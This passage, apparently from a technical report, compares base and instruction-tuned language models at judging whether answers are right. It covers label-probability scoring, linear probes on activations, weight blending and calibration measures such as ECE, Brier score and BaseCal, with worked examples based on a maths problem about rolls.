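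Seven pairs of base and tuned models can be compared, although the number given in the paper's text is six. In all seven, the tuned model had the higher average over eight zero-shot datasets, by 1.2 to 9.5 points. However, the base model was more accurate in four of the pairs on MASSIVE, a set of voice-assistant requests with 60 labels. Tuning lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on MASSIVE from 60.4% to 43.8%, but raised it from 24.2% to 50.6% on MTOP, another set of assistant requests. With 500 items per dataset, an accuracy near 65% has a margin of error of about 4 points, which is larger than some of the gaps on MASSIVE but far smaller than the two changes for Llama-3.2-3B.

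Ganesh and colleagues counted unusable outputs as wrong and did not report how many there were, so the scores are overall accuracies.

A ninth dataset, ATIS, contains questions about air travel, and its prompt included five demonstrations. The base model scored higher than its tuned version in five of the seven pairs. Llama-3.2-3B scored 88.2% before tuning and 31.4% after it. A model could score 74.6% by always answering "flight", the label of that share of the test questions. All seven base models scored above 74.6%, but three of the tuned models scored below it. These three may have written something other than a permitted label, or the demonstrations may have misled them.

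Whether tuning helps may also depend on what the demonstrations have to teach. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, separated tasks where examples bring out something the model already knows from tasks where the right answer depends on the examples themselves. Predicting how one particular person will answer a survey belongs to the second kind. They tested three pairs, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and found these significant differences:

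| Kind of task | Comparisons | Tuned model higher | Tuned model lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and ability | 24 | 8 | 2 |
| Answer depends on the examples | 76 | 7 | 35 |

Sorensen and colleagues tried three prompts on each tuned model and kept its best result, but tried only one on each base model. This should have favoured the tuned models, so an unsuitable chat template is unlikely to explain the losses in the second row. One explanation they proposed but did not test is that tuning gives models strong priors that a few examples can't override. This fits the earlier finding that Flan-PaLM followed flipped labels less readily than its base model.

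Judging the rolls problem is mostly a task of the first kind, since arithmetic determines whether the student is right. It would be closer to the second kind if the demonstrations came from a teacher who also marked solutions Incorrect for leaving out units. A base model might then learn the teacher's rule from the examples more easily than its instruction-tuned version would.

### Judging whether a solution is wrong

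Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CriticBench*, tested both solving and judging on the same models. The judging test used about 3,800 responses to questions in maths, common sense, code and other areas, and asked whether each response was correct. They measured judging with an F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of responses labelled wrong that really were wrong, and R is the share of wrong responses that the model labelled wrong. Four base models from 2023 have a tuned counterpart from the same developer. The Llama-2 chat models also had reinforcement learning from human feedback. All the judging prompts in this table included examples:

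| Model | Solving accuracy, base | Solving accuracy, tuned | Judging F1, base | Judging F1, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 31.7 | 34.2 | 41.3 | 42.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 39.4 | 41.7 | 32.5 | 47.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.5 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 59.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 58.4 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 53.7 |

Instruction tuning changed solving accuracy by at most 4 points but judging accuracy by as much as 15, and the two sometimes moved in opposite directions. Llama-2-70B became worse at solving and better at judging, while Mixtral became better at solving and worse at judging. The accuracy gap between base and tuned versions on solutions is therefore a poor predictor of the gap on judgements.

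These F1 scores are weak evidence that any of the models could judge well. Since 51.63% of the responses were wrong, a program that always answered "wrong" would have P = 0.5163 and R = 1, which gives an F1 of 68.1, higher than any of the eight judging scores. Some of the differences between base and tuned models could reflect only how often each answered "wrong". A missing verdict would also lower R, and *CriticBench* does not report format compliance.

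The researchers also tested the tuned models without examples, asking only for the verdict. The three Llama-2 chat models scored between 58.4 and 67.6, and Mixtral's tuned version scored 33.4. The researchers left out the base models because they follow instructions less well, so we can't compare base and tuned versions in the test closest to the zero-shot rolls prompt.

### Comparing label probabilities

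Label scoring removes missing verdicts from the comparison. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) used label scoring to test whether models know statistics about the US population, such as how common diabetes is among people of a given age and income. As in the rolls example, the paper rescaled the probabilities of the permitted answers to sum to one.

The paper compares five base models with their tuned versions on 94 zero-shot tasks. In every pair, the tuned model's average score was at least as high as the base model's. Scores on several tasks rose from zero, while scores on a smaller number fell, mainly for DeepSeek and Gemma 3. Both kinds of model scored low, and the paper's main text concludes that tuning does not change performance substantially.

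A rise from zero is hard to interpret because of how the score works. In simplified form, it is

score = 100 × max(1 − D / D₀, 0)

D is the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and D₀ is the distance for the better of two trivial guesses. One guess gives both answers 50%, and the other gives all the probability to the answer that is more common overall. Suppose 10% of a group has diabetes. Always answering "no" misses each of the two true probabilities by 0.1, so D₀ = 0.2. A model that estimates 15% has D = 0.1 and scores 50, while estimates of 25% and 90% both score zero. A rise from zero to 50 after tuning could therefore reflect either a small correction or a very large one.

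This result is compatible with the base models' lead on GSM8K because the two studies measured different things. Plečko and colleagues compared one set of probabilities for each question, so neither model could lose marks for format or gain from extra attempts. *CLASS-IT* (2025) also describes zero-shot tests scored by log-probability, on much smaller models with 100 and 140 million parameters. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions did not differ strikingly in accuracy.

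### Blending base and tuned weights

A pair of models gives only two points of comparison. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, made models in between by mixing the weights:

W(λ) = W_base + λ(W_tuned − W_base) = (1 − λ)W_base + λW_tuned

The interpolated model is the base model at λ = 0 and the tuned model at λ = 1. If a weight is 0.20 in the base model and 0.28 in the tuned model, λ = 5/8 gives 0.20 + 0.625 × 0.08 = 0.25. The same calculation applies to every weight and needs no further training.

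The experiment covered 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, blended at nine values of the weight λ. The test used 21 datasets with 1 to 20 demonstrations in plain text, some scored by label probabilities and others by reading the model's answer. Without blending, the base model had the higher average in nine pairs and the tuned model in the other nine. Over all 18 pairs, the base models averaged 59.4 and the tuned models 59.1.

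In 17 of the 18 pairs, some blend did better than both originals. The largest gain was for Llama-3-8B, which scored 59.4 as a base model, 58.3 after tuning and 61.9 halfway between. In the remaining pair, Mixtral-8x22B, the base model did best. So in every pair, a model with less tuning had better few-shot performance than the fully tuned one.

Most of the gains over the better of the two original models were 1 to 2 points. İrsoy and colleagues chose the best λ on the same datasets they used to report the gains, so the gains look somewhat larger than they would on new data. They suggest that tuning makes models wordier and may cause them to forget some of what they learned in pretraining. Averaging two related sets of weights might also help for reasons unrelated to instructions. Averaging two different tuned versions of one base model would test this.

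The blends also followed open-ended instructions less well. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares a model's responses with GPT-4's, the blends with the best few-shot scores had win rates 0.9 to 16.6 percentage points lower than the fully tuned models. The largest loss was for Llama-2-70B, whose best blend had λ = 2/8. Raising λ to 5/8 kept nearly all of the tuned model's instruction-following ability and gave a few-shot score of about 64.5, which was 5.9% higher than the tuned model's and slightly below the base model's 64.8.

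Results also differ between tasks, although the averages are even. On MMLU, with five examples and label scoring, the tuned model scored 1.5 to 7.5 points higher than the base model in eight of the nine Llama pairs. Tuning can thus improve the choice of a label even when it does not improve few-shot performance overall.

### Paired results by task

The table below brings these results together. Scores are averages over the pairs, in per cent except for F1, and a dash marks an empty cell. The last column gives the number of pairs in which the tuned model did better:

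| Task | Output | Examples | Scoring | Base | Tuned | Tuned ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's intent, eight datasets | Label | 0 | Free generation | 46.4 | 51.7 | 7 of 7 |
| User's intent, MASSIVE only | Label | 0 | Free generation | 52.1 | 51.6 | 3 of 7 |
| User's intent, ATIS | Label | 5 | Free generation | 83.6 | 69.1 | 2 of 7 |
| One person's survey answers | Label | 1 to 21 | Free generation | 41.6 | 40.1 | 0 of 3 |
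| MMLU, Llama models | Label | 5 | Label scoring | 63.9 | 66.5 | 8 of 9 |
| Population statistics | Label | 0 | Label scoring | – | – | 5 of 5, with ties |
| Is the solution wrong? (F1) | Label | 0 | Free generation | – | 55.0 | – |
| Is the solution wrong? (F1) | Label | Few | Free generation | 47.6 | 50.9 | 3 of 4 |
| Is the solution wrong? | Label | 0 or few | Label scoring | – | – | – |
| GSM8K | Solution | 0 | Any of 20 outputs | 88.9 | 68.7 | 1 of 8 |
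| GSM8K | Solution | 8 | Any of 20 outputs | 91.2 | 91.7 | 4 of 8 |
| MedCalc | Solution | 0 | Any of 20 outputs | 60.0 | 49.5 | 2 of 8 |

Only the GSM8K rows in this table give complete results for the same pairs with and without examples. The base models' apparently larger gains in the intent rows cannot be attributed to the examples alone, because ATIS is a different dataset with one dominant label.

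The table has no averages for the population statistics because Plečko and colleagues published that comparison as charts. The other empty cells concern judgements of solutions. *CriticBench* has no zero-shot scores for base models, and none of these studies compared the label probabilities of base and tuned models on right and wrong solutions. A researcher could fill both gaps by giving each base model and its tuned version the same zero-shot prompt with the *CriticBench* responses, then recording their written verdicts and label probabilities. Reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong solutions would prevent a model from scoring well by always answering "wrong".

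## Reading a judgement from a base model that does not state it

A base model that answers the rolls problem with a worked solution may have lacked the information for a judgement, or may have had it and written something else. Researchers can investigate which by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each label at a point in the text where a label would be natural, or by training a probe, a small classifier, on the model's internal activations.

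### Label probabilities after a cue

Adding the line "Answer:" to the end of the zero-shot rolls prompt makes a label a more natural continuation, and the software can read the two label probabilities there. A single item reveals little, so it helps to run the same prompt on a corrected copy of the solution, in which 74 becomes 84 and 24 becomes 34. Suppose the results are:

| Solution shown | P(Incorrect) | P(Correct) | Rescaled score for Incorrect |
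|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (24 rolls left) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Right (34 rolls left) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The label mass is now 0.75, up from 0.05 in the earlier example. But the model favours "Incorrect" for both solutions, so its forced choices are no better than always answering "Incorrect". The wrong solution does get a higher score for "Incorrect" than the right one. If this happened in most pairs like this, the model would have information about correctness, hidden by its general preference for "Incorrect". The forced labels would reflect only that preference if neither solution tended to score higher.

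A measure called AUC helps to tell these cases apart. It compares every wrong solution in a test with every right one:

AUC = (pairs in which the wrong solution scores higher + half the ties) / all pairs

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A constant preference for one label shifts all the scores by the same amount, so it can change accuracy but not AUC. Correcting for the preference with an empty input, as Zhao and colleagues did, also leaves AUC unchanged when there are two labels.

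*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used label probabilities to have models judge their own answers. Nearly all its results come from base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Each model first answered a question. A new prompt then repeated the question and the model's answer, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ended with "The proposed answer is:". The researchers called the probability of the first option P(True).

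Without demonstrations, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. Demonstrations improved calibration more than they improved AUC. This suggests that the models could already separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent, and the demonstrations mainly helped them express the difference as a sensible probability.

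The tests included full solutions to GSM8K problems, so they resemble the rolls task. Across the five kinds of question, the largest model's answers were far more likely to be right when P(True) was above 50%. The model judged short answers much better when it saw five of its attempts at the question before judging one of them, but this helped less with maths solutions and code.

The same study shows how a forced choice can miss a judgement. When the researchers replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply. Even the largest model chose this option too rarely, and 20 demonstrations did not fix the problem. A base model could therefore seem unable to recognise that none of the listed answers is right partly because it avoids the phrase "none of the above".

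*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) uses probabilities to compare six checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, three from before instruction tuning and three from after. The prompts described a situation and an emotion, then asked for a rating from 1 to 11, for example of how pleasant the situation was. Because a base model might continue the prompt without giving a number, the researchers took the most probable of the eleven numbers as the model's rating.

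After the first stage of pretraining, the model's ratings separated different emotions less clearly than people's ratings did. The separation grew most during mid-training. It changed little during instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, although later training concentrated the probability on fewer numbers. Scoring only written ratings could have made tuning seem responsible for a pattern the base model already had. Clear separation does not show that the ratings are right.

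### Probes on internal activations

A probe does not require the model to favour any particular word. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, at every token. A logistic-regression probe turns one such list, h, into a probability:

P(right | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b to minimise

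−(1/N) Σ log P(yᵢ | hᵢ) + α‖w‖²

The first term is the average loss over N examples with true labels yᵢ. The second penalizes large weights, and α sets how strongly. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

For the rolls task, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Collect several thousand maths problems with students' solutions, half of them wrong, and label each solution.
2. Run the base model on each problem and solution without asking for a judgement, and save one layer's activations at the last token.
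3. Fit the probe on 80% of the problems, using some of them to choose the layer and α.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy and AUC on the other 20%.
5. Run the base model on the rolls problem and the student's solution, and give the activations to the probe.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose there are three, with h = (0.8, −1.5, 0.4), w = (1.0, 0.9, −0.5) and b = 0.2. Then

w · h + b = 0.8 − 1.35 − 0.2 + 0.2 = −0.55

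and σ(−0.55) ≈ 0.37. The probe gives the solution a 37% chance of being right, so its judgement is Incorrect, even if the model would go on to write a solution of its own.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, applied this method to six base models and no instruction-tuned ones. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and books and made ungrammatical copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained probes to distinguish the copies from the originals and tested the probes on separate collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

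On CoLA, one of these collections, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of about 0.82. Ranking sentences by the length-adjusted probability the model gave them had an AUC of about 0.69. The base model therefore had information about grammar that its sentence probabilities did not fully reflect.

The researchers also gave the models demonstrations, asked whether each sentence was grammatical, and compared the probabilities of "Yes." and "No." The probes were more accurate than these answers for every model on every English collection. This is the most direct evidence here that a base model can contain more information than its answers show. But the comparison used accuracy, so a preference for "Yes." or "No." could explain part of the difference.

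Probes can also predict a number, such as a problem's difficulty. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models. They used 500 problems from the AMC, a maths competition for school students, whose difficulty ratings came from students' results. They also used programming problems from Codeforces, a competition website. They measured success by the rank correlation between the probes' predictions and the ratings.

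The highest correlation on AMC problems, 0.884, came from a Llama model with further training on reasoning. The base models scored between 0.824 and 0.878. Four pairs had these correlations:

| Model | AMC, base | AMC, tuned | Codeforces, base | Codeforces, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.860 | 0.864 | 0.624 | 0.757 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.868 | 0.874 | 0.649 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.841 | 0.849 | 0.630 | 0.616 |
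| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 0.878 | 0.860 | 0.590 | 0.678 |

Tuning made little difference on AMC problems but often a large one on programming problems. All the models received their prompts in a chat template, which may have suited the tuned models better.

The researchers prompted the models for solutions and did not mention difficulty, so a base model can have information relevant to a judgement even when it is prompted for something else. The correlations are probably slightly too high, because the researchers tried many layers and token positions and reported the best result for each model.

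### Surface cues and unused information

A probe may learn anything in the activations that correlates with its training labels. For example, hard competition problems may contain different words from easy ones. A useful control is to train a second classifier on the text alone.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used probes on Qwen2.5-Math and GPT-OSS-20B to predict how difficult AMC problems are for humans. The probes' predictions correlated with human difficulty at 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for a linear model based on weighted word counts and 0.15 for question length.

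The word-count model reached a correlation of about 0.73 without using activations, so the base-model probes' correlation of 0.88 is better compared with 0.73 than with zero. This comparison is approximate because the two studies trained on different sets of problems. The probes still did better than word counts, but much of the difficulty rating was predictable from the words alone.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes another control, this one for prompt length. The study used probes to predict whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass. Prompt length alone predicted this with an AUC of 0.657, so the researchers removed from each activation the part that a linear function of prompt length could predict. The probe had an AUC of 0.881.

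Wang, Qiu and colleagues checked that their probes had not just learned to recognise unlikely text. They used pairs of grammatical sentences in which one was less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probes were worse than the models' text probabilities at identifying the more plausible sentence. The probes were also trained on artificial errors but worked on ordinary grammatical ones, which makes it less likely that they relied on a quirk of the training sentences.

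For the rolls task, the researcher could give each problem one right and one wrong solution that differ only in a few digits. Both solutions should go into the same set, training or test, so that the probe cannot succeed by memorizing the problem. A word-count classifier trained on the same split would show how well word counts alone predict whether a solution is right.

A probe can also track something related to correctness rather than correctness itself. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models, two of them base models, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. On topics far from the training data, the predictions mostly followed how strongly a model favoured one option, whether or not that option was right. Predicted accuracy was often high on questions the model consistently got wrong. The training changed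 the models' weights, so the study does not show what a probe would find in an unmodified base model.

A model can predict its own accuracy without self-knowledge. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B each learned to predict which questions it and the other model would get right. When the prompts left out the answers, each model predicted its own results about as well as the other model did. They may have learned only which questions are hard. Kadavath and colleagues had found a small advantage for models predicting their own results. This matters less for the rolls problem, where the judgement is about the student's work.

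A probe might also calculate part of the answer itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could recover the right result of a calculation with over 90% accuracy, even when the model gave a wrong one. The activations might contain the result, or they might contain only the original numbers, from which the probe had learned to calculate it. The researchers thought it more likely that the probes refined partial information about the result. In the rolls example, a flexible probe might learn to multiply 6 by 14 and compare the result with 74. Using a simple linear probe limits how much it can calculate.

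Even if the information is in the activations, the model may not use it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) treats presence and use as separate questions. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Kissane and colleagues ran this kind of test on refusals and found that removing one direction almost eliminated them in two base models.

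Lugoloobi and Russell ran a similar experiment on problem difficulty. They shifted the activations of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the probe's direction while it solved maths problems. Shifting them towards "easy" improved its accuracy, so the direction affects the output. But the model also wrote more code and repeated itself less, and these changes could explain the improvement even if the model doesn't use an estimate of difficulty.

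For a more specific test, the researcher could shift the activations in the direction that the rolls probe associates with right solutions, then read the label probabilities after "Answer:". If "Correct" became more likely relative to "Incorrect", and shifts of the same size in random directions had no such effect, the model would probably be using the information in that direction for its judgement.

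### Confidence before and after instruction tuning

Label probabilities are also a measure of confidence, and instruction tuning often makes them less reliable. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six pairs of models on MMLU. They grouped predictions by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

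ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If all of a model's predictions had 90% confidence and 70% were right, the error would be 20 points. The averages over the six pairs, in per cent, were:

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | ECE, letter probabilities | ECE, P(True) | ECE, stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 68.1 | 6.2 | 9.6 | 39.3 |
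| Tuned, plain text | 71.8 | 19.3 | 27.2 | 54.8 |
| Tuned, chat template | 72.9 | 22.0 | 28.8 | 60.8 |

The tuned models were more accurate but worse calibrated, with or without a chat template. In the base models, P(True) was much better calibrated than a percentage stated in words, so reading probabilities can help even when a base model gives a readable answer.

Good calibration does not show that a model can judge, though. For P(True), the researchers asked about all four options of each question, so 25% of the proposed answers were right. A program that always said 25% would have a calibration error of zero and no ability to tell the options apart. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), helps to detect this. The program would score

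0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875

and lower scores are better. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had a calibration error of only 2.1% but a Brier score of 0.1882, so its P(True) values were no more useful than the constant 25%. Llama 3.1 70B's base version scored 0.0992, which requires real information about which answers were right.

A poorly calibrated model may still have the information needed for a judgement. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback were badly overconfident, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. For two labels with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, this temperature gives about 0.76 and 0.24. This lowers the model's confidence but keeps the labels in the same order, so the judgement does not change.

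Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, show that instruction tuning can raise the probability a model gives to the start of a wrong answer. They studied factual questions where the model began a wrong answer even though the possible first tokens of the right one had a combined probability of at least 20%. In one example, the model wrote "Mos", which had a probability of 0.31, although openings of "Saint Basil's Cathedral" such as "Saint", "St" and "C" had a combined probability of about 0.50. The wrong first token had a probability of about 0.30 in base models of all sizes, but in instruction-tuned models its probability rose with model size, reaching 0.57 in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

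Such cases made up 3% to 10% of the tuned models' wrong answers. The paper's headline range of 16% to 47% also includes answers that started with a correct token and then went wrong, such as "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". That range probably overstates how often the models had the right answer available, because the probability of "Adam" covers both names.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, use the better calibration of base models to correct their tuned counterparts. The tuned model writes a response y of T tokens to a prompt x. The base model then reads the prompt and response, and the confidence is the average probability it gives to the response's tokens:

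confidence = (1/T) Σ P_base(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

BaseCal does not change the response. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, it lowered the calibration error from 17.3% to 3.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 34.1% to 11.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 21.2% to 2.7% for OLMo 2 7B. On Natural Questions, its error was still 23% to 32%. Adjusting the temperature with labelled examples lowered the error there to between 5% and 13%, but BaseCal needs no labels.

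Running a second model takes more compute, so Tan and colleagues also trained a linear function to estimate the base model's final activations from the tuned model's. Passing these estimates through the base model's output layer gives an approximate confidence. Compared with the best existing methods that need no labels, running both models reduced calibration error by 43% on average, and using the estimates reduced it by 35%.

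BaseCal could give misleading results on the rolls problem. Suppose the tuned model writes "Incorrect", and the base model assigns a probability of 0.03 to "Incorrect" and 0.02 to "Correct" because most of its probability is on words that begin a solution. The formula would give 3% confidence, although "Incorrect" is the more likely of the two labels. Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 first would give 60%.
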